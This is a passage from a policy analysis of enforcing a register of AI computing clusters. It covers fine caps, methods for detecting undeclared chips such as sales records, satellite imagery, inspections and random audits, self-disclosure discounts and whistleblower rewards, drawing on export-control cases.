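For smaller companies, the AI Act's general rules cap fines at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. That protects ordinary start-ups, but under the EU's definition a company with fewer than 250 employees can count as small if its turnover is at most €50 million, regardless of its assets. A start-up with 200 employees, €10 million in turnover and billions in chips could qualify, unless a larger company held a substantial stake in it. At 3% of turnover, its maximum fine would be €300,000. Article 101, which covers model providers, has no such exception, and a cluster law should not have one for operators above a certain number of chips.

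A maximum fine based on turnover can be far too high for a large retailer. If a chain with $600 billion in sales failed to declare 18 chips that its research team had bought for about $560,000, a fine of 10% of turnover would be $60 billion. Officials would not impose that, and EU rules on proportionality would not allow it. In a 2025 data protection case involving the furniture chain ILVA, the Court of Justice held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, but that the actual fine must also suit the circumstances. The retailer would still have to rely on the authority's judgement of what fine is proportionate.

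The table compares three ways of setting the maximum. The fourth operator is the university laboratory, and its turnover is the whole university's income.

| Operator | Cluster's cost | Turnover | 10% of turnover | 3% or $17 million, whichever is higher | 10% of turnover or the cluster's cost, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative firm | $4 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
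| New developer | $4 billion | $200 million | $20 million | $17 million | $4 billion |
| Retailer | $560,000 | $600 billion | $60 billion | $18 billion | $60 billion |
| University laboratory | $560,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | $30 million | $100 million |

Basing the alternative maximum on the cluster's cost solves the problem of the new developer, which the fixed sum does not. A "whichever is higher" rule cannot help the retailer or the laboratory, because it can only raise the maximum. The act could also cap fines at ten times the cost of the undeclared cluster. This would reduce the retailer's maximum from $60 billion to $5.6 million and leave the illustrative firm's at $5 billion. An honest miscount would need a separate, much lower limit.

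All of these rules are hard to apply to state-owned operators. Officials have to decide whether a state company's group includes the other companies the state owns. In 2016, when reviewing a nuclear power deal, the Commission combined the sales of China's state-owned energy companies because it was not convinced that they made decisions independently of the government. A government that fines its own company also moves money between public accounts, and it can refill the company's budget afterwards. The AI Act lets each member state decide to what extent fines apply to public bodies. Some of the largest clusters may belong to armies and national laboratories, which have budgets but no sales, so a fine of 10% of turnover would be zero.

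## Whether authorities can find a cluster that nobody declared

A maximum fine of 10% of turnover deters the illustrative firm only if the firm expects the authority to find, prove and punish more than 8% of hidden clusters. Nobody has measured that percentage for computing clusters, but evidence exists on how well each detection method works and how long smugglers and weapons programmes have escaped notice.

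### Checking what was declared and finding what was not

Inspectors can check a declaration by counting the chips at the site and comparing the total with the form. To find an undeclared cluster, they have to search a whole country, and if they find none, they can't be sure that none exists.

Baker and colleagues divide the search in two, because an undeclared cluster can be inside a data centre that officials know about or at a site that nobody has reported. They point out that a company planning a violation will choose the method least likely to expose it, so the chance of detection is roughly the chance that the weakest part of the system would catch the violation.

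One proposal for finding undeclared clusters is to track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use national intelligence agencies. It treats satellite images, inspections of suspect sites, suppliers' documents and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined violator could get round each of them. But avoiding one method can increase exposure to another. For example, a company that pays for an unusual building to hide a cluster from satellites has to let the builders into the secret.

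Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centres. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they expect a state could hide a site of that size. If developers learn to train models across distant sites, 20 such sites could do the work of one with 100,000 chips. Searching data centres would also waste inspectors' time, because most data centres contain no AI chips. The chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

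They are mainly concerned with governments that cheat. They think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the violator is a company. A company can't order the electricity utility, the planning office and the customs service to keep quiet. If a government wants its companies to hide chips, though, other states face the harder problem of detecting cheating by a government.

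### Sales, shipping and financial records

Chip makers' sales records are the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these and leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill almost eight clusters the size of the illustrative firm's.

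Sales records would quickly expose a careless company. If sellers had to report every large sale, and the company had bought 128,000 chips and declared none, an official could find the discrepancy by comparing the sellers' reports with the company's declarations. Records can also reveal an implausible buyer. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Florida case allege that Janford Realtor bought chips bound for China although it had never completed a property deal.

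A seller knows only where it first shipped a chip. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had shipped the server to Malaysia. The shipping record gave investigators a customer to question, but they would not have learned from it that the server was in China.

Loan records may describe hardware that the owner has told nobody else about, because lenders want to know exactly what they can seize. Chinese documents showed that a system with 72 Nvidia chips had served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million in Shanghai, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Company accounts are less precise. A $4 billion purchase will appear in them, but perhaps only as equipment belonging to a subsidiary, and an auditor has no particular reason to ask whether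 anyone declared it.

### Electricity and permits

The illustrative firm's cluster needs about 180 megawatts, and no utility could overlook a new customer of that size. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about 1 megawatt, and one of 100 needs about 0.1. Koopmanschap and Barten note that millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as the 100-chip cluster. Electricity use also reveals little about what the computers are doing, since a data centre that stores bank records uses power around the clock too. A company that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records at all.

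Permits fill some of that gap. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes how the research organisation compiles its public database of large AI data centres, American operators normally need an air quality permit for diesel backup generators and gas turbines. The applications list the number and size of the generators, and often include the address, the owner and blueprints. Many local governments put them online, but others publish nothing. A permit also describes what a company plans to build, so a company could get permission for an ordinary data centre and fill it with AI chips later.

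### Satellite images, heat and cooling equipment

Three features distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.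 A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis. They say that if owners do try to hide their sites, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Epoch AI's database covers 96 data centres, which need up to 19.6 gigawatts in total, an average of about 204 megawatts each. The illustrative firm's cluster is slightly smaller than that average. At its launch in 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI put the database's coverage at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. It says many sites below 100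 megawatts may be missing.

That 46% does not measure how likely an authority is to find an undeclared cluster. Epoch AI has no legal powers and concentrates on the biggest recent sites, so an authority that could demand documents should find more. But Epoch AI learned of many sites from company announcements and news reports, and a company with an undeclared cluster would try to avoid both.

Satellite images are least useful when the hidden cluster is inside a known data centre. Epoch AI uses a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers can draw, and about 80% of the time the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If a company declared 100 megawatts and used 140, the images might not reveal the extra 40 megawatts, which is enough to run more than 20,000 H100s. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious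 cooling fans outside. Heat images taken from drones help show whether a building is in use, but not what its chips are computing.

Images don't identify tenants either. DayOne Data Centers owns some of the largest Malaysian sites in the database. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that DayOne cut ties with a local unit of Megaspeed, the company that sold computing power to Chinese customers, only after the United States had put the unit on a trade blacklist.

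### Inspections and intelligence

Inspectors can determine whether a building contains AI chips if they know which building to inspect. They can also check a data centre against its plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no extra rooms.

An inspection can still fail. In the case against people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, prosecutors allege that inspectors counting servers in August 2025 saw non-working replacements, after the real ones had gone to China. They also allege that the group falsified the identity of equipment before a Commerce Department visit that December. Because counting servers is not enough, inspectors would do better to choose some machines at random, switch them on and check the identity of the chips electronically.

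Authorities may also arrive too late. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026 after the FBI asked for help in tracing Nvidia chips. They found empty server racks and no chips, according to Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into networks and recruit informants without the owner's cooperation. Many people may know about a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain data centres. The number of contributors could fall as AI takes over more engineering work.

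Intelligence agencies are more useful for warning an authority about a cluster than for proving its case. The law often restricts spying on domestic companies, and an agency may refuse to tell a court how it learned of a cluster. The authority would then have to use the warning to find evidence it could present openly, such as invoices or the chips themselves.

### How long smuggled servers escaped notice

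American prosecutors have charged 14 defendants in at least five cases over Nvidia equipment that allegedly went to China. The cases concern illegal export rather than failure to declare a cluster, but they involve the same hardware and similar problems of detection.

*Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) values the equipment in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion or more. The charges became public in March 2026, seven months after the allegedly false count. One defendant has pleaded guilty and agreed to provide information if prosecutors want it. Another, a co-founder of the company, has pleaded not guilty.

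Greg Lui's case took longer. Prosecutors accuse Lui, who owns a Californian computer company, of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The department credits an FBI investigation with uncovering the sales. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged conduct took place in 2023 and 2024 and that the indictment followed in September 2026. Lui's company received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, which left a large trail of payments to follow. Investigators may have known about the scheme well before the indictment, so two to three years is an upper estimate of how long it stayed hidden.

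Officials suspected Megaspeed much sooner. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says the department opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company.

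The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, more than two years after the first suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the company had announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. Monitoring worked quickly in this case, but turning a suspicion into a penalty was slow, and both affect the detection probability.

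### How long weapons sites stayed hidden

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have looked for undeclared sites for decades. The table gives approximate dates for five well-known cases. Each period starts when the work began, except for the Syrian chemical sites, where it starts with the declaration that should have included them.

| Undeclared site or programme | Hidden | Years | What led to the discovery |
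|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's uranium enrichment programme | 1982–1991 | 9 | Defeat in war, a defector and the inspections that followed |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2000–2002 | 2 | An announcement by an exiled opposition group |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006–2009 | 3 | Western intelligence; Iran told inspectors days before the public announcement |
| Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor | 2001–2007 | 6 | Photographs obtained by intelligence agencies |
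| Syrian chemical weapons sites | 2013–2024 | 11 | Gaps that inspectors noticed in the declaration, then the fall of the government |

Routine inspections of declared sites did not on their own uncover the undeclared nuclear work in Iraq or Syria. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited a research centre where scientists were doing undeclared enrichment work in other buildings. In Syria, satellites photographed a building for years, but pictures taken inside it revealed that it was a reactor. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

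Iran argued that it did not have to declare Natanz until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A rule that required companies to declare a cluster only once it was running would similarly let them keep it secret while they built it.

The five sites stayed hidden for 6.2 years on average, which corresponds to a chance of discovery of about 16% a year. The chance for weapons sites in general is probably lower, because the table can't include sites that nobody has found. Three of the five stayed hidden for longer than the five years that the American government usually has to bring a civil penalty case.

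Companies should be easier to catch than governments that hid nuclear weapons programmes, because those governments controlled their own police and could imprison anyone who talked. But powerful intelligence agencies made finding those programmes a priority, and they may not put as much effort into finding one company's undeclared cluster.

### Estimating how many clusters are missing

An authority can estimate how many clusters it has missed by comparing its register with a second, independent search. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

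Suppose a register contains 180 clusters. A separate team, which has not seen the register, finds 60 clusters, and 54 of them turn out to be registered. If the register contains 90% of the clusters that the team found, it probably contains about 90% of all clusters. The estimated total is therefore:

180 × 60 / 54 = 200

Twenty clusters are missing from the register. The team has already found six of them, which leaves 14 that nobody has found.

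Because the second search included only 60 clusters, the true share on the register could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. The number missing could therefore be anywhere from about 9 to 45.

A larger problem is that the method assumes the team is as likely to find an unregistered cluster as a registered one. That may be true of a university that forgot to file, but not of a company that avoided the register on purpose, because it will also have tried to hide from everyone else. Suppose another 40 clusters are so well hidden that they appear on neither list. The three numbers in the calculation don't change, so the estimate is still 200, but the real total is 240 and 60 clusters are missing instead of 20.

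If the team found two of those 40, the estimate would rise only to about 207, so the authority should treat the result as a minimum. It should also estimate the numbers of large and small clusters separately, since large ones are more likely to appear on both lists and make the register look more complete than it is.

The two lists also need different sources. If the team started from company announcements, it would mostly find companies that are open about their clusters and have probably declared them.

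Random audits avoid much of this problem because the owner cannot influence which cases officials choose. The sampling that Baker and colleagues propose would work well here. An authority could draw serial numbers at random from the manufacturers' production records, so a well-hidden chip would be as likely to be selected as any other. It could then require the owner of each selected chip to show where it is.

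The next table shows the chance that such a sample includes at least one chip from a hidden cluster, if officials draw from all 20.2 million chips.

| Chips in the hidden cluster | Sample of 1,000 chips | Sample of 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% |

A national authority would sample only chips sold to its own country's companies, so it could get the same results with a smaller sample. The owner of a sampled chip may claim to have sold or scrapped it, and some owners will be telling the truth. The rule that an unexplained chip counts as part of an undeclared cluster would matter most in these cases.

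Random audits also give a better estimate of how many chips are missing. If officials cannot find ten chips in a sample of 1,000, about 1% of all chips, or 200,000, are unaccounted for. If they find every chip in the sample, up to 0.3% of all chips, or about 60,000, could still be missing. That result would therefore rule out a hidden cluster the size of the illustrative firm's, but not one a third of that size.

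### Staff, budgets and skills

BIS, an obvious candidate to run an American register, had $87 million for export enforcement in the 2025 financial year. That is about 2% of the cost of the illustrative firm's cluster, and it had to cover every kind of controlled technology, including AI chips. Peters, who runs export enforcement, told Congress that its resources were "spread thin". The president asked for a 123% increase in his 2026 budget. Congress has provided some extra money, which Peters wants to spend on staff, data analysis, training and work with other countries.

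He also pointed out that enforcement brought in far more than it cost. In the same year it produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, $81 million in criminal forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. This is a good argument for a larger budget, but it is weak evidence of how many violations BIS misses, because a single large settlement can double a year's total even when detection has not improved.

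Even a small agency could afford random audits. If tracing a chip cost $5,000 on average, a sample of 1,000 chips would cost $5 million, or 6% of the 2025 enforcement budget. Continuous searching would cost more because the authority would need staff who can read satellite images, estimate power use from cooling equipment, follow payments through several countries and recognise a fake server.

These skills are scarce outside a few research groups and companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the consultancy SemiAnalysis sells its own model to businesses. An authority could buy this data, but it would still need its own engineers to challenge a company that disputed the results.

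### The chance of detection for large, medium and small clusters

The evidence supports only rough ranges. The ranges in the table are judgements about a domestic authority that receives chip sellers' records and has enough staff to check them. The third column assumes that the authority proves and wins between half and three quarters of its cases. The last column divides the illustrative firm's gain of $3,125 per chip by the probabilities in the third column.

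| Size in H100s | Found within five years | Found and penalised | Penalty needed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large: 100,000 or more | 60–90% | 30–70% | $4,500–$10,400 |
| Medium: 10,000 to 100,000 | 20–60% | 10–45% | $6,900–$31,000 |
| Small: below 10,000 | 1–20% | 0.5–15% | $21,000–$625,000 |

The estimated chance of finding a large cluster is high because it would leave traces in sales records, electricity connections and satellite images. The upper estimate is only 90% because a company could put the chips inside a declared data centre or hold them through a third party. Medium clusters are visible from above unless the owner hides them well, but authorities would have to distinguish them from hundreds of other data centres of similar size. For small clusters, satellites are nearly useless, and even checking a sample of 1,000 chips would usually miss them.

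If the authority has a 30% to 70% chance of finding an undeclared cluster, the penalty needed to deter the illustrative firm is between about $570 million and $1.3 billion, or 1.1% to 2.7% of its turnover. At a 10% chance, the penalty needed rises to $4 billion. The 10% figure is more realistic if the authority cannot see sales records, or has them but lacks the staff to compare them with the register.

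The firm can also influence which row it is in. If it spread its 128,000 chips over 13 sites, each would have fewer than 10,000, and an authority that relied on satellites might find none of the sites. An authority that compared the firm's purchases with its declarations would still notice that none of the chips had been declared. Sales records are therefore more useful than better satellite images, at least for detecting companies that buy their chips openly.

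They help less with small clusters, whose owners can buy chips second-hand or a few at a time. At the illustrative firm's rate, hiding 1,000 chips would bring in about $3 million. With a 1% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $312 million to deter the owner. That is ten times what the chips cost, and few owners of such a cluster could pay it. The authority will mostly depend on people who work at these clusters to report them.

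## Rewards for self-disclosure and for whistleblowers

The people who build and run a hidden cluster know what an authority would otherwise have to work out from satellite images and sales records. An engineer can give the address and the number of chips. An accountant may have an email showing that a manager decided not to file a declaration, which would help prove that the violation was wilful. A government can get this information by reducing the penalty for a company that reports itself, or by paying and protecting employees who report their company.

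### What a company should pay if it reports itself

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's report of its own violation before the authority knows of it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much an offender who reports should pay in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, an offender who stays silent pays a penalty *s* with probability *p*, while one who reports pays a smaller sum *r* for certain. An offender who cares only about the average cost reports if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the law sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, breaking the rule costs the same on average as it would without self-reporting, so the law deters as many people.

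The illustrative firm earns $400 million by hiding a cluster for a year. With a 10% chance of detection and a $4 billion penalty, its expected penalty is also $400 million. If reporting itself cost $2 billion, half the full penalty, the firm would stay silent because that is more than the expected penalty. If reporting cost $100 million, the firm could hide the cluster for a year, report itself and keep $300 million. If reporting cost $399 million, the firm would save $1 million on average by reporting, and it would keep almost nothing from the year of concealment.

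The right discount depends on the chance of detection. The table assumes that the full penalty is just large enough to deter the firm.

| Detection probability | Full penalty | Most the firm would pay to report itself | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4 billion | $400 million | 90% |
| 30% | $1.33 billion | $400 million | 70% |
| 50% | $800 million | $400 million | 50% |
| 70% | $571 million | $400 million | 30% |

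The third column is constant because a penalty of G/p multiplied by p is G. A company that reports itself should therefore pay back roughly what it gained, however likely detection was.

Self-disclosure also saves the authority money. Suppose 20 of 200 companies have hidden clusters, and the authority investigates a random tenth of the companies at $1 million each. It spends $20 million and finds about two clusters. If all 20 offenders report themselves, it investigates a tenth of the other 180 for $18 million, and the register gains 20 clusters instead of two. The authority still has to investigate, because companies report themselves only if they fear detection.

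In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders have already received their whole gain when they decide whether to report. A company that reported a hidden cluster would also give up future gains. Suppose the company has hidden its cluster for a year and could earn another $400 million by hiding it for one more. If the penalty stays at $4 billion, the extra gain equals the expected penalty, so the company won't pay anything to report. If the penalty doubles to $8 billion, another year of hiding leaves the company $400 million worse off on average, so it would again pay up to $400 million to report now. A discount for self-disclosure therefore works much better when the full penalty grows with time.

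If the firm believed it had only a 5% chance of being caught, it would pay at most $200 million to come forward, whatever the actual chance was.

### The discount in export control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers a discount for self-disclosure in its penalty guidelines for settling cases. *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (BIS, 2024) revised these guidelines in September 2024. The director of export enforcement first decides whether a case is "egregious", meaning particularly serious. This depends mainly on whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how far the violation harmed national security or foreign policy. Officials then look up the base penalty. The sums in brackets are what the illustrative firm would face if an implementing act treated its cluster's $4 billion cost as the value of the transaction.

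| | Ordinary case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the violation | Up to half the transaction's value ($2 billion) | Up to half the statutory maximum ($4 billion) |
| BIS learned of it in another way | Up to the full value ($4 billion) | Up to the statutory maximum ($8 billion) |

Finally, officials raise or lower the base penalty for other reasons, such as exceptional cooperation, but never above the statutory maximum. The guidelines used to give percentages for some of these adjustments, for instance up to 25% off for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages because companies had come to expect the reductions even when other facts counted against them.

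Before the revision, the base penalty in an ordinary case could not exceed $125,000 if the company disclosed the violation, or $250,000 if it did not. A company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale therefore faced at most $125,000, whereas it now faces up to $50 million. The four base penalties had not changed as of August 2026, according to CustomsMobile.

Before the revision, a company that found a significant violation and deliberately did not disclose it lost only the penalty discount. BIS now also treats that decision as a reason for a heavier penalty. A company might respond by not looking for violations, since the rule applies only to those it has found.

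For the illustrative firm, disclosure halves the maximum base penalty in both ordinary and serious cases, so reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is at least 50%. If silence turned an ordinary case into a serious one, the firm would face $2 billion if it disclosed and $8 billion if it was caught, and a 25% chance of detection would be enough. That might persuade the owner of a large cluster, which an authority with good sales records could have a 30% to 70% chance of finding and penalising, but it would not persuade the owner of a small one.

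BIS has a fast track for minor violations. Companies can describe them in a short report, combine a quarter's worth in one submission, and normally expect a warning letter or a notice of no action within 60 days. This would suit the university laboratory that miscounted its broken chips. But convenience alone may not produce more reports. Ten months after BIS first introduced the fast track in 2022, it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*.

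### Bosch and Exyte

The Bureau of Industry and Security recently settled with two German companies that had disclosed their own violations. The larger case concerned Bosch, which has annual revenue of about $90 billion. According to the bureau's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), two subsidiaries sold the Chinese company Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. The products came from outside the United States but needed American licences because Bosch or its suppliers had made or tested them with equipment based on American technology.

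A Bosch compliance employee misread the rule in August 2020 and told managers that it did not affect the sensors. Suppliers warned the sensor subsidiary several times that it did. In May 2023 one of the subsidiary's own employees sent senior managers internal guidance that also indicated the rule affected the sensors. The managing director told another executive to "make sure that answers here are controlled by you". The executive met the employee, but BIS found no evidence that anyone followed up afterward, and sales continued for another 16 months.

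Bosch paid a civil penalty of $36.2 million, exactly half the value of the sales. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company because it disclosed the conduct promptly, cooperated fully and corrected its procedures, and because they found no aggravating circumstances, according to the Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Bosch also had to give up its $11.4 million profit, but $3.6 million of that counted towards the civil penalty. The total cost was about $44 million, almost four times the profit.

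If BIS had discovered the sales itself and charged the maximum of about $145 million, Bosch would have paid 3.3 times as much. On those figures alone, disclosure saved money only if the chance of detection was above 30%. The threat of prosecution was probably another reason to disclose.

Exyte's case, over illegal transfers within China, involved much less money. Its Chinese subsidiary had not realised that deliveries by local distributors needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* values the goods at $2,850,030, so the $1.5 million penalty was 53% of their value. That is slightly more than the highest base penalty for an ordinary case that a company disclosed.

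Exyte therefore paid a slightly higher rate than Bosch, which had ignored repeated warnings for four years. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the Exyte penalty unusual, because nearly all earlier disclosures had ended with a warning letter or no action. In two exceptions it cites from 2024, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 on shipments worth $17.1 million, or 3%, and Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million on $6.67 million, or 49%. A company considering disclosure therefore can't tell whether it will pay nothing, 3% or about half of the shipments' value. Troutman Pepper Locke expects more companies to deal with violations privately if BIS becomes harsher. An implementing act could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the reduced penalty in advance.

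The timing of a disclosure can also decide the outcome. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) describes the case of Extreme Networks, whose Russian subsidiary sold networking equipment to a missile manufacturer. The company received a whistleblower's report in April 2022 and began an internal investigation, but it told prosecutors only in October, days before a journalist published the story. Prosecutors decided that this was too late for the treatment Bosch received, but still agreed not to prosecute because the company had investigated in good faith. Extreme Networks paid about $2.5 million in all, more than five times its revenue from the sales. Bosch paid about 61% of the revenue from the sales in its case, although its conduct was also less serious.

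For clusters, a company should likewise no longer qualify for the reduced penalty once it learns that an inspector, an employee or a journalist is about to expose the undeclared cluster. Otherwise its best strategy would be to hide the cluster until that moment and then report it.

### Paying employees for information

The Bosch employee who raised the alarm had little to gain by going to the authorities. The US securities programme, which Congress created in 2010, gives employees a reason to do so. When someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one person.

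*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, they revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but this gap is the best reason to expect that rewards would help expose undeclared clusters. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and said nothing.

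A small increase in employees' willingness to report can make detection much more likely. Suppose 200 people know about the illustrative firm's hidden cluster and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 63%. For a small cluster that only ten people know about, the same reward effect raises the chance from 1% to about 5%. That is still low, but a fivefold increase cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by four fifths.

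Rewards set as a share of the penalty work only if the penalty is large. Under American chemical weapons rules, the penalty for a missing report is $9,624, so a 30% share would be less than $3,000, and few people would risk a career for that. With a $4 billion penalty, a 10% share would be $400 million, far more than anyone needs as an incentive. A law could instead set a fixed reward per undeclared chip, perhaps $1,000, up to a limit of $20 million. An employee who reported a cluster of 1,000 chips would then be paid $1 million even if the owner went bankrupt.

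Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed a similar programme for export control in April 2025. Their Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects in cases based on their information. The bill does not appear to have become law and, if still pending, would lapse when this Congress ends in January. It would reward reports of smuggled chips, but not reports of chips that a company bought legally and failed to declare.

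Employees who helped to hide a cluster may know the most about it, but they risk punishment if they report it. The economists Angelucci and Han point out that schemes offering employees lower penalties for reporting are rare, while schemes for companies often also protect the staff involved. An act could promise immunity to the first employee who reports a hidden cluster, unless that person ordered the concealment. Managers would then have to worry that a colleague would report first, which would give the company another reason to disclose quickly.

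### Protection against retaliation

In 82% of the cases in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales knew the name of the employee who blew the whistle, that employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so they would not cover an electrician or accountant who noticed an undeclared cluster. However, California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

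The EU's AI Act extended the EU's whistleblower directive to violations of the act from August 2026. The directive also protects contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees, whom SB 53 does not cover. An employer that dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. Neither law provides for a reward. Protection may be enough for someone who already wants to report, but an engineer who expects never to work in the industry again could reasonably want compensation too.

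### False reports, secrecy agreements and state secrets

Rewards could attract false or worthless reports. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Sorting tips takes staff time, but the SEC pays nothing unless a tip leads to a successful case. Claims about clusters should be easier to check than claims about accounting, because an inspector can visit the address and count the chips. A competitor might still send a false report to get inspectors into a rival's building, so the act should punish people who lie.

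Employees may also wait for the reward to grow. If the illustrative firm's penalty rose by $11 million a day, an employee entitled to 10% would gain $1.1 million for each day of delay. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and a fixed sum per chip would remove most of the incentive to wait. Companies also fear that employees will bypass internal channels. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the date of the internal one. This gives the company time to disclose the violation itself.

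Many AI companies make staff sign secrecy agreements. American securities rules bar companies from using such agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC, which fined J.P. Morgan Securities $18 million in 2024 for agreements that restricted clients' contact with the agency. An implementing act should contain the same ban. An employee can report a cluster's location and size to officials without revealing the design of the company's models, which the company has a legitimate interest in protecting.

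Whistleblowers are harder to protect when a cluster is a state secret. The EU directive does not cover people who disclose classified information, and some of the largest clusters may belong to armies or intelligence agencies. A government could let their staff report to an inspector with a security clearance. That would help if an agency had hidden a cluster from its own government, but not if the government had ordered the concealment. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could oblige other states to offer asylum to people who expose their own government's secret clusters, but reporting would still be risky.

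### An amnesty when the register opens

A company that legally owns a cluster when the duty to declare begins needs no amnesty because it can comply by filing on time. But a company that bought smuggled chips would be admitting to another offence by declaring them. If it expects prosecution, it will keep the cluster hidden, and the register will be incomplete from the start. A one-time amnesty could let such owners declare their chips in exchange for a reduced penalty.

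The closest precedent concerns foreign bank accounts. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at the Swiss bank UBS, told American officials how the bank helped clients hide money. In 2009 UBS agreed to pay $780 million and later to hand over information on thousands of accounts. That year the tax authority opened a disclosure programme for people with hidden accounts. They had to pay back taxes and generally a penalty of 20% of the highest balance, while the law allowed a penalty of up to half the balance for each year an account went unreported. By 2018 more than 56,000 people had used this programme and its successors and paid $11.1 billion in total. Birkenfeld went to prison for his part in the scheme but received a $104 million reward in 2012.

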